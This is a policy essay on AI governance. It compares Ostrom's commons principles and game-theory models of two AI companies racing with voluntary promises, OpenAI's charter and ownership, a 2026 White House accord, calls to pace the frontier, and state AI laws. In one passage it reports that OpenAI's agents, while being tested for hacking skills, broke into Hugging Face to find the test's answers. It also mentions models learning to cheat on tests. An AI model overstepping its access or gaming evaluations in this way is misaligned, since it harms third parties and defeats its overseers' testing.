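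In the Turkish port of Alanya, fishers used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they listed the spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved one spot along, so everyone had an equal chance at the good ones. Cheating was easy to catch, because the fisher entitled to a good spot would be there to claim it. The fishers had dealt with an externality that individual bargains or a distant ministry probably would not have solved.

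By comparing successes and failures, Ostrom identified eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and the users, and answer to the users.
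5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets the users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups within larger ones.

In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence supported these principles fairly well. This is some of the best evidence that people can restrain themselves without a ruler, but it doesn't show that they can do so without compulsion. The villagers of Törbel had to pay fines, and Alanya's fishers relied on a national law that recognised their cooperative's authority.

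The principles become harder to apply as the group grows. The main communities in Ostrom's book had between 50 and 15,000 members, who mostly lived near one another and expected their children to stay. In a 1999 article, Ostrom and colleagues noted that global resources involve far more people with less in common, and that conditions now change too fast for people to learn slowly. Humanity also has only one planet to experiment on, so it can't copy a neighbour's success as a village can. A global agreement also needs the consent of governments that can refuse to join. AI agents might make it easier to monitor use and settle disputes, but they could also be the fastest and least predictable users of the resources people are trying to share.

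Clear boundaries also exclude people. A village can protect its pasture by keeping strangers off it, but this doesn't help a stranger who has nowhere else to graze a cow. Ostrom's principles therefore address harm among members much better than poverty among outsiders.

Countries have sometimes prevented a global harm together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Only a few companies made these chemicals, substitutes became available, and members restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Advanced AI also depends on a small number of companies, so a similar treaty against some of its dangers may be possible. Countries have done much less to share income. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and on average they have given less than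 half of that. The 25% levy in the example would share a fifth of everything the economy produced.

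## Whether AI companies' promises can replace binding law

Taxes and treaties take years to arrange. The companies that build the most capable AI have often offered a quicker alternative by promising to be careful. They know their systems better than any legislator, and several of their leaders say the technology could do catastrophic harm. They also compete hard for customers and investors, so they are a good test of whether voluntary cooperation among profit-seeking institutions can protect outsiders.

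### Why two careful companies might both race

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between pausing for safety work and racing ahead.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 each | A 0, B 6 |
| **A races** | A 6, B 0 | 1 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1 each instead of the 4 each would get if neither raced. Making promises sincerely doesn't help much, because each company is still afraid of what the other will do.

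A law that fined any company 3 for racing would change this. Racing would then be worth 3 to A if B paused and −2 if B raced, so A would pause either way. Both companies would get 4 and neither would be fined, so they could freely agree to be bound, much as Buchanan and Tullock's group could agree to give up its veto. The fine must be more than 2. At 1.5, racing alone would still bring in 4.5, more than the 4 from pausing together, so one company would race while the other paused.

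Companies that expect to compete for many years might pause without a law requiring it. Suppose each pauses every year until the other races, and then races forever. A company earns 4 a year while both pause, or 6 in the year it cheats and 1 a year after that. If next year's profit counts for a fraction w of this year's, pausing is worth 4 / (1 − w) and cheating is worth 6 + w / (1 − w), so pausing is more profitable if w is above 0.4. Most businesses value future profit more than that. But each company must be able to see whether the other is pausing, and cheating must not bring a permanent lead. If AI speeds up AI research so much that racing for one year while the rival pauses leaves the rival permanently behind, the company that cheats earns 6 every year, and cheating is more profitable however much the company values future profit.

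The table also leaves out people outside the companies. Suppose they suffered most of the harm from accidents, so that racing together brought each company 5 instead of 1. The companies would then be content to race and would oppose the law. Friedman left harms like this to government. Heath would tell managers to hold back anyway, but only a law would make them do so.

### Charters and ownership

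OpenAI's founders tried to change what an AI company was for. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of the company's later restructuring, quotes a 2015 message in which Sam Altman imagined a project where "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

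OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's values were good enough and whether the time had come to step aside. It can also revise its promises to humanity. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, though the charter is still on its website. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026) reported fears that the company would now put profit first. A missing word is weak evidence of how a company behaves, and the charter still discusses safety at some length, but OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to make these changes.

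OpenAI's ownership is harder to change. In 2019 the company created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace any of them at any time.

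This gives the Foundation a lot of power but mixed incentives. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presented it as an advantage that the Foundation's stake grows with the company's success. But like a public fund that owns AI shares, the Foundation loses money whenever a safety measure lowers the company's value. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves.

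Outsiders have little say in whether AI companies keep their promises to the public. Both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to incorporate in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and only if they own enough of it. People harmed by that neglect would have to buy a sizeable stake in the company before they could sue over it.

State officials had more influence, because attorneys general supervise charities. In late 2024, OpenAI planned for its nonprofit to give up control. After months of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI promised that its mission would always guide safety decisions. The threat of legal action therefore seems to have contributed to some of the strongest parts of the new structure.

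Anthropic added another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose some of its directors, and over time they will choose a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees could resist pressure from a few impatient investors but not from nearly all of them.

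Even directors who cared only about humanity might choose to race if they thought a rival company was more reckless. Two companies can each believe this about the other, and so both race. In its charter, OpenAI gives a similar reason for staying at the cutting edge, which is that safety advocacy alone would have too little influence.

### What became of the 2023 promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was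 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13%.

| Part of a promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

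Companies did best on the first promise in the table, which is also good advertising. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 companies scored zero. But profit doesn't explain the whole pattern. Half the companies scored zero on offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws, and a company that offers such rewards has good reason to publicise them.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Most of the promises didn't require it to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the companies hardly build models. A high score also doesn't prove that the promise made a difference, since the company might have done the same without it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%, perhaps because the members already cared more about safety.

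Some promises were also too vague to check. For instance, companies committed "generally" to protecting children. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. Wang and colleagues blame the scheme's design, because the White House created no way to monitor what companies did. For about half of these promises, the public still can't tell three years later whether companies kept them or whether the promises changed anything.

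### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration obtained a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models, an internal team is to check the monitoring, an outside auditor is to assess it, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee everything. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

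Trump's "super intelligence" accord isn't legally binding. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord had no dates at first, but the six companies that signed agreed to some on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

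| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These promises are better than the 2023 ones in one respect, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set a common testing method or create a government-appointed auditor, so each company can pick its own.

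An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid the auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies might choose stricter auditors than the factories did, since a scandal could ruin an AI company. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, and few firms would want to lose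 a customer that pays so much.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI research. That month, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, its agents worked together to break into another company, Hugging Face, in search of some of the test's answers.

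In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, citing this incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic agreed to do alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. His plan fits the two-company game fairly well. The evaluators let each company see whether the other is pausing, and Amodei asked for government support with the second step because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

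The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, Sacks argued that their companies are so far ahead that they could simply slow down. He accused them of wanting a cartel and rules written to suit themselves.

If only one company followed this advice, it could end up with 0 while its rival got 6. If both agreed to slow down, their agreement would resemble the vending machine agents' deal on drink prices, and a court would have to decide whether it protected or exploited customers. Sacks also pointed out that companies face huge lawsuits if their products enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers avoid unpredictable models. If the risk of lawsuits and lost customers made racing worth at least 2 points less, no new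 law would be needed. But liability is itself binding law, and it can't make a company pay more than the company is worth.

Amodei believes that competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then became more interested in those practices, an effect he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks or more, so a company can pause alone, at least briefly. Amodei concedes that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals therefore copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, which does more harm than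 good if those practices are inadequate.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) doubts that any AI company can restrain the industry it profits from. He observes that Amodei's concern wasn't great enough to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared his outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

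In his November essay, Amodei partly addresses this objection by proposing legislation. Companies would have to assess risks and accept embedded evaluators, and the government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one.

### Who would gain from the rules

Critics say Amodei's plan would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, but they disagree about how. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new competitors. Researchers quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* worry instead that regulators would approve dangerous models because nobody knows how to test them reliably. In the same article, policy researcher Charlie Bullock says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only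 one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent.

A single law could have both faults if it demanded paperwork that only large companies could afford and limited the government's power to stop them, so the details matter more than who proposed it. A $10 million audit costs 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion, so it favours the larger company unless the law exempts small ones. A waiting period for the most powerful models mainly delays whoever is ahead, which at present includes Anthropic, so it is hard to dismiss the whole plan as self-serving. But Bullock is right that a company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's essays.

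Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. They probably never have, but the companies in the two-company game would ask for a penalty that made them better off, as long as it applied to their rivals too.

### What three states require

By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law for the largest AI developers.

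| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies much of the burden that The American Conservative warns about. California uses the same threshold for its main requirements.

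California's law shows how promises and legislation can work together. A company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the company for violating it, whereas OpenAI could once drop this kind of commitment at will. Whistleblowers can reveal violations that outsiders would miss. But a company can still race its competitors while following its framework if the framework demands little.

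The fines are also small. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. In the two-company game, that is far below the penalty of 2 needed to stop either company from racing. These laws mainly produce information that regulators and courts can use.

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Under the state's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show they have already lost money or property, which may be difficult when the main danger lies in the future. The suit could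 also lead executives to give fewer warnings if those warnings become evidence against them.

### Speed against reach

The best argument for relying on promises is that they can take effect faster than laws. The six companies are due to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators and had begun working with some by November. Companies can also change a test as soon as they discover a model has learned to cheat on it, whereas a legislature would have to amend a law.

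Congress has been much slower. A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the Frontier Act, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. A bill still generally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, which could remove existing binding rules, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

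Governments can also shut out smaller companies without passing a law. In August 2026, officials met with OpenAI, Google and other large companies to discuss the oversight of advanced models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that they couldn't see the resulting rules. A legislature has to publish its laws, so companies that weren't consulted can at least read them and object.

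Law is most useful against companies that don't want to cooperate. Microsoft could decline to sign the accord, but it must obey California's law if the law covers it. Promises are most likely to fail in the same situation, when one company thinks it can win by racing alone. Companies can use promises to try out safety measures quickly, but they can't depend on promises alone to stop a determined rival from racing.

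A national law has a similar weakness, because it can't bind companies abroad. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. One 90-day wait would leave them well ahead, but three, one for each new generation of models, would use up the lead. The United States and China would then face the same choice as the two companies, with no court above them to impose the penalty. Amodei's third step is meant to address this, but by late 2026 the two governments had agreed on little more than a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
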